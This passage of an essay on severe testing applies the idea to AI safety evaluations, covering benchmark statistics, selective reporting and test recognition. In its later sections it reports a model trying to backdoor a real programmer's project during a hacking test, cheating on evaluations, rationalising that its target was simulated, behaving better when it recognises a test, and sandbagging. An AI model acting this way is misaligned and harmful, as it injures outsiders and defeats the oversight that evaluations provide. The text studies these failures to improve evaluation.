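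Mayo replies that the theory has passed a severe test if its successes really would be an amazing coincidence were it false. Chalmers denies that it has, because the theory could be right about the experiments and wrong in other contexts. But in that case the theory would be false without its successes being a coincidence, so his own argument from coincidence fails too.

Newton's theory, for example, correctly predicted the motions of planets, comets and tides for two centuries, even though it is false. Its success was no coincidence, because general relativity implies that Newton's law is very nearly right where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly. Chalmers says that replaced theories stay reliable in the domains where such arguments have supported them. Mayo takes this to support her own position, because it means the evidence never supported the whole of Newton's theory. If it had,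 scientists who accepted Einstein's theory on the same grounds would have accepted two theories that contradict each other.

The tested part of a theory is easier to identify afterwards than at the time. In 1850 a physicist could reasonably have said that Newton's law had passed severe tests for the orbits of the planets, but the law gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. Mayo concedes that scientists may later have to correct their understanding of what the evidence supported. They can reduce this risk by stating how accurate they think the theory is. *Confirming the Null* (2024) proposes testing whether a theory's predictive error, on a chosen measure, stays within a stated margin. This deals with rivals that differ only slightly from the theory. It would have helped with Mercury, whose orbit departs from Newton's prediction by less than an arcminute per century. But a margin that holds in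 the solar system might not hold elsewhere.

Chalmers also argues that to explore new domains, scientists have to assume that a theory is true there. Mayo thinks they need only derive predictions from it, or rely on the parts that all the surviving rivals share. Her example is a pulsar, a rapidly spinning star that emits regular radio pulses, in orbit with a companion. Physicists estimated the masses of the two stars from relativistic effects, without assuming that any one theory of gravity was true. They then derived each theory's prediction for how gravitational waves would affect the orbit. A theory by the physicist Nathan Rosen implied that the orbital motion would slow down, but it sped up, as general relativity predicts. Another surviving theory had an adjustable number that allowed it to fit the result as well. Mayo's argument is stronger, because someone who derives predictions from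 several rival theories can't be assuming that all of them are true.

Mayo denies that her account confines scientists to small claims. She thinks a single local result could sometimes establish a large theory, if no other theory would predict that result. Will conjectured that the pulsar might provide such a test for a wide class of metric theories. Even if he is right, the test would distinguish only among metric theories, so it would still depend on the equivalence principle.

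Mayo's account of when varied evidence helps also supports Roberts. She says that different experiments strengthen a claim only if a source of error in one would not cause the same error in the others. Several scales that agree can rule out a fault in any one of them, but they don't show whether a man's weight has stayed the same because of his diet or a pill. Experiments on gravity in the solar system may differ in every other respect, but they share a location, so varying them does not help rule out a law of gravity that is different elsewhere.

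According to Mayo, Chalmers had moved closer to her position by 2009. He accepted that scientists can, at least sometimes, separate the tested parts of a theory from the untested parts. He also accepted that a theory's successes support the whole theory only if no smaller part of it would account for them.

### Relying on a theory beyond its tests

Scientists use theories in conditions where nobody has tested them. Roberts suggests that they report severity relative to a stated set of assumptions, which need not have passed severe tests themselves. For example, physicists have severely tested claims about the ten post-Newtonian parameters, relative to the equivalence principle.

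However, the right assumption can make any test look severe. If we assume that only people who know all fifty state capitals can speak, the exam that anyone can pass by speaking aloud has a severity of 1. Roberts would therefore be impressed by a severe test only if its assumptions let us measure something we couldn't otherwise measure, and do so in several independent ways. If the measurements disagreed, we would know that an assumption was wrong. A written exam, for example, would disprove the assumption about speech, because some people who can speak would fail it. The equivalence principle meets Roberts's requirement, because it gives the ten numbers their meaning and allows physicists to measure the deflection of light by several methods, which have so far agreed.

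Roberts calls this a risky test of the assumptions, not a severe one, because we generally can't calculate how often false assumptions would survive it. Some would certainly survive. For example, if the equivalence principle fails only in distant galaxies, measurements near the Earth will still agree.

Bayesians can deal with far-fetched rivals by giving them low prior probabilities. Roberts thinks a typical physicist would respond similarly, ignoring speculative possibilities until some evidence gives a reason to take them seriously. Suppose T has a prior of 0.5 and all the rivals that Roberts's recipe could produce have a combined prior of 0.001. If the evidence eliminates every theory except T and these rivals, the probability of T rises to 0.998. But if the rivals have a combined prior of 0.25, the probability of T can't rise above two thirds, however many tests T passes in the region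 where the rivals agree with it.

The answer therefore depends on the combined prior of the rival theories. Each rival may be far-fetched, such as a law of gravity that changes at the edge of the solar system, but there are endlessly many of them. It is plausible that some theory matches Newton's wherever Newton's has succeeded and differs from it elsewhere, since general relativity does that. A physicist in 1900 who gave such theories a combined prior of 0.001 would have been far too confident in Newton's theory.

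Error statisticians may need judgments of this kind too. Staley (2008), in *Error-statistical elimination*, uses judgments of implausibility, along with tests of the experimental assumptions, to exclude alternatives, and extends this approach from simple empirical claims to the equivalence principle. This seems closer to scientific practice than a strict worst-case rule. But a judgment that a rival is implausible is not an error probability, so a scientist who relies on such a judgment should report it separately from the severity.

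Mayo's policy is to claim support only for the parts of a theory that have passed severe tests. She thinks researchers who know which parts these are can see what they can safely use in a new domain and what to test next. Of the proposals, this one gives the most accurate account of what the tests have established, and Roberts's argument strengthens the case for it. The policy also explains why someone would look for the Nordtvedt effect, since a physicist who already accepted all of general relativity would have had less reason to look.

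It is less helpful to someone who has to act before the test is possible. An engineer planning a probe's course through a region no spacecraft has visited has to assume that gravity works there as it does here. If she states the assumption, as Roberts recommends, others can challenge it. But to decide how much to risk on it, she also needs some idea of how probable it is, even if she never gives it a number.

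## What AI safety trials without a failure rule out

AI developers often have to decide whether to release a system before anyone knows how it will behave in use. They rely partly on safety evaluations, which are tests whose results they offer as evidence that the system is safe in some respect. In many evaluations of language models, the AI systems that answer questions and carry out tasks in text, testers send the model several hundred prompts that ask for something harmful and count how often it complies. Researchers call a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule a benchmark.

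Suppose the model refuses every time. The narrowest claim this could support is that its failure rate on prompts of this kind is below some value r. A result would agree less well with that claim if it included at least one failure. If the true rate is r, all of n independent trials are clean with probability (1 − r)^n, so

SEV(failure rate < r) = 1 − (1 − r)^n

As in the water example, this one calculation at the boundary also covers every higher rate.

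AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. After a clean run, the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent has a severity of 0.995, but the claim that it is below 0.1 per cent has a severity of only 0.41. The table gives the severity of four such claims for different numbers of clean trials:

| Clean trials | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
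|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| 520 | 0.995 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2,100 | over 0.999 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.63 |

If n trials produce no failures, they support the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n with a severity of 0.95. To support a rate below one in a million at that severity, testers would need about three million clean trials. Even at a rate of one in a million, a service that received ten million such prompts a day would fail about ten times a day. The claim that the model never fails has a severity of 0 after any number of trials, because a low enough failure rate would almost always go unnoticed.

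Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same calculation in terms of "false certification", the probability that a model with a given failure rate produces a clean result. This is one minus the severity. Kaur applies it to eight sets of test prompts, including AdvBench, HarmBench (400 prompts), StrongREJECT (313) and XSTest (250). Seven of the eight are big enough to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent with a severity of 0.95, which takes 299 prompts. None is big enough to support "below 0.1 per cent", which takes about 3,000, since the largest has 2,100. The comparison measures only size, not what the prompts test. XSTest's prompts, for example, are harmless ones that check whether a model refuses too much.

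### What the calculation assumes

The formula requires independent trials, but benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template. In an extreme case, 520 prompts might be 20 questions, each worded in 26 ways, and the model might fail either every version of a question or none. That would leave only 20 independent trials, and the severity for a failure rate below 1 per cent would fall from 0.995 to 0.18.

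Usually the prompts in a family are only partly alike. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, a standard correction treats 520 prompts as about 153 independent ones, which gives a severity of 0.79. Kaur warns that this correction is rough and recommends modelling the correlation directly. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from family to family, gives about 0.92. A reader can't work out the severity from the number of prompts alone.

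Testers also have to decide what counts as a trial. Kaur's example is a report by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude 2. The testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found that four prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The failure rate per prompt is about 1.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But users receive individual responses, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful ones, which could be anywhere between 4 and 20 out of 1,640.

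The second assumption is that the test prompts resemble the prompts the model will receive in use. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in English but complies with them in Zulu. An English benchmark would never detect this, however many prompts it had. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the benchmarks are supposed to represent attacks and most real queries aren't attacks. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check how well the benchmarks represent them.

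Finally, the scorer has to recognize failures. If it recognizes a proportion s of them, the severity becomes 1 − (1 − sr)^n. For the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, a scorer that recognizes half of the failures reduces the severity from 0.995 to 0.93, and one that recognizes a tenth reduces it to 0.41. Testers can measure s by giving the scorer responses they know to be harmful.

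Even when all three assumptions hold, the claim may be less useful than it sounds. A model that refuses every request, harmful or not, will never fail this kind of test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a statistical analysis of eight safety benchmarks, points out that a model can raise its overall safety score by indiscriminately refusing more requests. It also shows that the eight benchmarks measure different abilities, so a good average across them doesn't support a claim about safety in general.

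### One failure compared with none

Kaur's main method is to calculate a Bayes factor comparing two possible failure rates, one half the other. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the result favors a rate of 0.5 per cent over 1 per cent by about 14 to 1, but favors 0.05 per cent over 0.1 per cent by only 1.3 to 1.

How far the evidence should have to shift the odds depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The evidence then has to shift the odds a hundredfold to justify release. This takes 915 clean trials if the higher rate is 1 per cent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 per cent. If no one can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't double the odds once the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur concludes that evidence about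 the rarest harms must come from something other than larger benchmarks.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful response. For 520 prompts and a higher rate of 1 per cent, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale. Both results favor the safer hypothesis here, the clean one by 14 to 1 and the single failure by 7 to 1, because a model that failed 1 per cent of the time should have failed about five times. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a clean test can outweigh a failure that counts against the model. Kaur notes that a single failure counts against the model only when the higher rate is below about 0.27 per cent. Below about 0.13 per cent, the failure is also stronger evidence than a clean result, so a clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the higher rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent.

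Compared with no failures, one failure in 520 trials only slightly lowers the severity of the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, from 0.995 to 0.97, but it lowers the severity of the claim that the rate is below 0.1 per cent from 0.41 to 0.10. The claim that the rate is above 0.01 per cent then has a severity of 0.95, since a model with a rate that low would usually have had no failures. A benchmark of this size can therefore provide good evidence that a rare failure occurs more than once in 10,000 trials, but not that it occurs less often.

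The same reasoning applies to red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, has carried out one trial, not a hundred. But one skilled attempt can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails against the model being tested, the odds that the model is acceptable are multiplied by 9. The same shift would take about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent.

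If the attack also succeeded against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure would shift the odds by only 1.5 to 1. The severity of "this model is acceptable" would be 0.90 in both cases, because it depends only on how often the attack succeeds against unsafe models. Mayo's first condition, that the result agree with the claim, is barely met in the second case, but the severity figure doesn't show this. Testers should report both success rates. They can estimate the rate for unsafe models by trying the attack on a model they know to be unsafe, much as experimenters shook their apparatus to check that they would notice coordinated movement. Kaur says developers often have such models but almost never report the result.

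### What the benchmarks leave out

These calculations cover only harms that someone has thought to test for. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81 per cent) check only for known risks with predetermined prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of known risks, and only two look for risks that nobody anticipated. Just 72 of the 210 document their blind spots.

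The review also found that 166 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures, typically without a confidence interval. Without one, a reader who sees "0 per cent harmful" can't tell whether the upper limit on the harm rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less serious harms, so on most of them an insult and instructions for a weapon could count equally.

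Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate for each kind of request by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their example, the model Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of test prompts about self-harm and 15.2 per cent of those about sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But requests of the second kind were over 100 times as common, so the estimated rates in use are about 1 failure in 90,000 queries and 1 in 110. (The paper prints a figure equal to about 1 in 830 for the second, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

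This predicts what users will encounter better than the raw rates do, but it assumes that the model fails as often on real requests as on the test prompts. It also gives little weight to rare requests that could lead to enormous damage, so evaluators also need to judge how serious each harm would be.

### A trial that found no benefit

Some evaluations test whether people can do something dangerous with an AI system's help that they couldn't do without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The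 main outcome was whether they completed a set of three core tasks.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The AI group did 1.4 percentage points worse, with a 95 per cent interval from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. The interval therefore excludes a benefit of 7 points or more, and the claim that the benefit was smaller than 7 points passes with a severity of roughly 0.97.

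The researchers had designed the trial to detect a much larger effect, an increase in the success rate from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent. In a survey described by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, 77 forecasters and experts gave predictions before the results came out, with a median forecast of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. If either increase had been real, the AI group would have beaten the other group by more than it did over 99 per cent of the time. The trial therefore severely tested, and supported, the claim that the benefit was less than 15 percentage points.

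In relative terms, however, both predictions were that AI would slightly more than double the success rate, and the trial doesn't rule out a doubling nearly as well. Nine people succeeded, four of them in the AI group. If AI had doubled each person's chance of success, about two thirds of the successes should have been in that group, and five or more of the nine would have been there 86 per cent of the time. The same calculation for other effects gives approximately:

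| Claim: AI multiplied the chance of success by less than | Expected share of successes in the AI group | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no benefit) | 50% | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.98 |

Hong and colleagues report a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for this ratio. Its upper end would normally correspond to a severity of 0.975, but the calculation in the table gives 0.93. With only nine successes, different methods don't agree closely.

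The two scales lead to different conclusions because so few people succeeded in either group. The forecasts implied about 30 successes in total, so the result is strong evidence against them, however much AI helped. But a trial of this size would have had difficulty detecting an increase from 5 to 10 per cent. Whether such an increase matters depends on how many people might try to misuse the technology, because doubling a small chance of success doubles the expected number of successes.

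The other results also suggest that it would be wrong to conclude that AI gave no benefit. For 21 of 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. In an analysis that combined all five of the trial's tasks, AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

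On one task, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63 per cent of the other group (p = 0.025). But this result counts only the 128 participants who attended nearly every session. Among all 153, the p-value was 0.059. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one of the four would have a p-value below 0.05 about 19 per cent of the time.

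The researchers also changed some of their plans, including the statistical test and the standard for success on one task. Rubin's warning about unplanned changes applies less strongly here, because they made both changes before learning which participants had used AI.

The trial could have underestimated what AI can contribute outside the laboratory. One of the trial's researchers notes, in a post published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well. For example, 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat the results of such tests as a lower bound on how dangerous a system is. The estimate will be too low wherever good tests are missing.

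The result also applies only to the models tested. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A claim about current models therefore needs a new trial.

### Testing until something passes

The severity of a clean result also depends on how many other tests the developer ran. Suppose a developer tests up to ten versions of a model on 299 new prompts each and reports the first clean run. If every version fails 1 per cent of the time, each run has a 5 per cent chance of being clean, but the chance that at least one of the ten is clean is 40 per cent. For k attempts,

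SEV(failure rate < r) = [1 − (1 − r)^n]^k

With ten attempts, this is 0.60 instead of 0.95. If the developer would have kept going until something passed, it is 0.

If all ten runs used the same version, reporting every run would solve the problem, because readers could add up the failures over 2,990 trials. The problem is harder to solve when the developer changes the model between runs, since earlier failures may no longer be relevant. A developer who finds three failures, trains the model to refuse those three prompts and repeats the test will find no failures, even if the model still fails on similar prompts. The second test needs new prompts, for the same reason that the cancer researchers at Duke needed patients whose data they hadn't used to build their model. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out research, recommends using test data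 only once, for the final evaluation.

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI evaluation concerns a ranking of general ability, not a safety test. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous responses they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered models in the real ranking and found that submitting several could help even when they were identical.

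Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, show the same effect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured how much their results vary across identical runs. It also checked the agents' improvements against data from a later year and found that the data used for tuning had overstated the gains.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), however, found no statistically significant sign of tuning or selective reporting when it compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that developers try to do well on with their estimated abilities on other benchmarks. The comparison used only 9 benchmarks of the first kind and 10 of the second, so it could have missed a small effect.

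Kaur recommends that developers register the harms they will test, the failure rates they want to detect and their criteria for release before they see any results. Current reports omit even basic information. In nine public documents about AI models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Kaur's proposed reporting form has 22 entries, including both numbers, but none for how many earlier versions or runs the developer tested. Without that number, a reader can't calculate the severity of a clean result, even if the rest of the form is complete.

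## From passed evaluations to the claim that an AI system is safe

A developer who reports every run can still claim too much for a clean one. Suppose a model refuses all 520 harmful prompts in a benchmark. The developer might draw any of the conclusions below, which become more ambitious from top to bottom:

| Conclusion | How it could be false despite the pass |
|---|---|
| The model didn't fail on these prompts | The scorer missed a failure |
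| It rarely fails on prompts like these | There were too few independent prompts, or the model had seen them in training |
| It rarely fails in use | Conditions in use are different, or the model behaves better when it recognizes a test |
| It lacks the ability or the tendency to cause this harm | The testers didn't draw out everything the model can do, or an obstacle in the test stopped it |
| It is safe | It causes a harm that nobody tested for |

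The zero-failure formula applies only to the second conclusion. The denial of the last conclusion is "the model is unsafe in some way", which is a catchall. Under the worst-case rule, a single harm that the tests couldn't detect reduces the severity of "the model is safe" to zero.

AI systems sometimes cause harms that nobody is testing for. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was measuring how well several models could break into a simulated computer network. Some of the models took action against real people and organizations outside the exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered this when it noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems.

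Mayo's answer to Earman therefore applies here. Evaluators can severely test narrow claims about particular harms, but each claim has its own rival hypotheses.

### Passing without being safe

A scorer can miss failures even when they are frequent. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of AISI's hacking evaluations, for example by searching the internet for the solution. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the program that looked for cheating may have missed some. Asking the models wasn't a reliable check, since they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

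A pass also means little if the benchmark's prompts were in the training data, or if the developer trained the model on the prompts it failed and then repeated the test. In both cases, testers need new prompts.

Conditions in use are harder to reproduce. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 prompts from two bias and safety benchmarks to one of OpenAI's models. They used both the ChatGPT website and the interface for programmers, each with web search on and off, and ran every prompt three times in each of the four settings. Web search reduced accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. In some settings, up to 21 per cent of the prompts got inconsistent answers across the three runs, and the model often refused a prompt in one setting but answered it in another. Most evaluations use only the programmers' interface, so a pass there may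 not carry over to the website.

For claims about ability, the main rival explanation is that the testers didn't try hard enough. AISI found that raising an AI agent's compute limit changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A model that fails a dangerous task under a low limit may succeed under a higher one, and someone who wants to misuse it can choose the higher limit.

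It also matters whether the testers decided in advance what would count as a failure. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher of the company's two thresholds for biological risk. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished a biology task in 16 hours without the model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what score would have crossed the threshold. Without an answer, nobody can calculate how likely a dangerous model would have been to pass, so the pass has no definite severity.

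AISI considers it much harder to test whether a model will misbehave than whether it can. The model needs a real opportunity to misbehave, and it may not take up the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for signs that four models would sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to engage with the research. A refusal doesn't show what the model would have done if it had accepted the work. Suppose a model refuses 50 tasks out of 100 and completes the other 50 honestly. The claim that it sabotages fewer than 3 per cent of the tasks it accepts has a severity of 0.78, compared with 0.95 if it had completed all 100 honestly.

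### A system that recognizes tests

The rival that worries evaluators most is that a system behaves well because it can tell that it is being evaluated. Suppose a system misbehaves in half of the trials it doesn't recognize as tests, and never in the ones it does. If it recognizes a proportion q of n independent trials, then

P(no failures) = [1 − (1 − q)/2]^n

For 100 trials this gives:

| Share of tests recognized | Probability of a clean result | Severity against this rival |
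|---|---|---|
| 50% | practically 0 | practically 1 |
| 90% | 0.006 | 0.994 |
| 95% | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Normally, 100 trials without a failure would support the claim that the failure rate is below 3 per cent, with a severity of 0.95. But if this system never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in use is 50 per cent.

More trials help if the system has to recognize each one separately. If it has a 99 per cent chance of recognizing each trial, the probability of a clean result falls from 0.61 with 100 trials to less than 0.01 with 1,000. But the system might identify the whole benchmark from something all the trials share, such as a stock phrase in the instructions. If it has a 99 per cent chance of noticing that phrase, the probability of a clean result is at least 0.99 for any number of trials.

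The hypothesis that a system recognizes every possible test and always behaves well in one would be a rigged rival in Mayo's sense, because it would agree with any pass by definition. But the hypothesis that a system recognizes 99 per cent of tests can be tested. Such a system will sometimes fail, should be able to tell records of tests from records of real use, and should behave worse as testers remove the clues. Testers can therefore investigate how often a system recognizes tests without relying on whether it passed them. A critic who responds to each new measurement by supposing that the system is even better at recognizing tests has gone back to the rigged hypothesis.

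Evaluators commonly measure recognition either by reading the reasoning a model writes while it works or by asking it afterwards what the exercise was for, and the two methods can give very different answers. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for simulated hacking tasks that were really tests of whether the model would stay within its instructions. Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs, but identified the purpose in 45 per cent when asked afterwards. The first figure could be too low, since a model may notice something without writing it down, and the second could be too high, since being asked may prompt the model to look for a hidden purpose.

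Evaluators also need to know how often a model suspects a test when it isn't being tested. A model that called every conversation a test would score 100 per cent on either measure without being able to tell tests from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that, during real work inside the company, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation 0.76 per cent of the time. Ideally, evaluators would report how often the same model suspects a test during tests and during real use, on similar tasks.

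The clues may come from outside the prompts. AISI ran an agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still worked out AISI's name, the identity of one of the people operating the agent, and a timeline of some of AISI's research.

### AISI's investigation of Mythos 5

The July 2026 incident led to the most detailed study so far of how a model's behavior relates to its beliefs about being tested. The models were working on "capture the flag" exercises, which involve retrieving a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given them open internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking.

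One Mythos 5 agent failed to break into the network, searched online for anything connected with the exercise, and settled on an uninvolved programmer's software project. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into the project and posted from a second account to vouch for the code. The programmer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

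Across 122 runs, AISI counted 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News points out that these are counts, not rates, and that one agent took most of the actions. More usefully, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent.

To find out why, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and edited it in up to 16 places, adding evidence that the programmer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it questions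 about the programmer. A simulator generated the responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack, or at least prepared to, in every run. When the researchers added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

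Mythos 5 would therefore have passed a test that consisted only of asking it whether the attack was acceptable, and the claim "this model won't attack" would have had a severity close to zero. Five of the other six models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, although for three of them it mostly disappeared when the question was whether the programmer was real. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models.

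When Mythos 5 claimed that the programmer was simulated, it often gave reasons that fail the basic requirement for evidence. For example, it concluded that an AI agent must be running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so the file wasn't evidence that the programmer was simulated. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favored the conclusion that let the model continue.

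This kind of reasoning also makes scoring harder. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that a program it uses to check records of its models' work would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

### Fewer attacks by newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. In each one, the model had already failed several times to complete a hacking exercise, and the researchers recorded whether it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also classified the main reason that each model gave for not going through with an attack:

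| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
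| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros don't support the same claim. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it couldn't work out how to carry out an attack, so it might attack if an attack were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached its context limit before the test ended.

Anthropic's newest models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also reasoned much more often that they might be in such a test. They may be less inclined to attack, or they may behave well because they are better at recognizing a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, that is, to the models acting more reliably as their developers intend. Giving all the models the same test doesn't settle the question. *Comparison requires valid measurement*,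 a 2026 paper on attack success rates, argues more generally that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison.

The second explanation, that Opus 5.5 recognized the tests, can account for the whole improvement only if it recognized nearly every scenario. Suppose Opus 5.5 is as inclined to attack as Mythos 5, so that it would attack in 60 per cent of the scenarios it doesn't recognize as tests. Its 300 runs consisted of three attempts at each scenario, so we can cautiously count them as 100 independent trials. If it recognized 95 per cent of the scenarios, its chance of a clean result would have been only about 5 per cent, compared with 55 per cent if it recognized 99 per cent.

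Both explanations could also be partly true. If Opus 5.5 recognized half of the scenarios, the other 50 would support, with a severity of 0.95, the claim that it attacks in fewer than 6 per cent of unrecognized scenarios. That would still be a large improvement on 60 per cent, but nobody knows how often the model recognizes a scenario without saying so.

Anthropic also reports, in its analysis of similar incidents, that biased reasoning like that of Mythos 5 has decreased over time across the models it has released. This is some evidence for the first explanation, real improvement, unless the newer models also recognized the tests that Anthropic used to measure the bias. Giving the same model more and less realistic versions of each scenario would better distinguish the two explanations. If the model's good behavior depends on recognizing tests, it should attack more often in the more realistic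 versions.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. If it believed nobody could get hurt, it may have attacked more often than it would in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of a problem. This seems right, because Mythos 5 said much the same about a real programmer.

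### Testing an evaluation on faulty models

As with a single red-team attack, testers can try a whole evaluation on systems known to be unsafe. Researchers can train a model to misbehave in a particular way, then give it to evaluators who don't know what the fault is.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores responses during training, and to hide this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three discovered it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data, did not. AISI later used a similar exercise to compare ten methods of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

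Three successes out of four suggest that such an investigation finds a fault of this kind about 75 per cent of the time, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 19 to 99 per cent. The estimate also combines teams with different levels of access. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts has the same access as the team that failed.

Estimating precisely how often an evaluation catches faulty models would require many such models. To support, with a severity of 0.95, the claim that it catches at least 90 per cent of them, the evaluation would have to catch 29 out of 29. If it caught 18 out of 20, the data would support only the claim that it catches at least 72 per cent, at the same severity. The faults must also differ, since 29 copies of a model with one fault are a single test of whether the evaluation detects that fault. When there are several kinds of fault, the one the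 evaluation misses most often determines the severity.

The researchers should also report how often the evaluation flags sound models.

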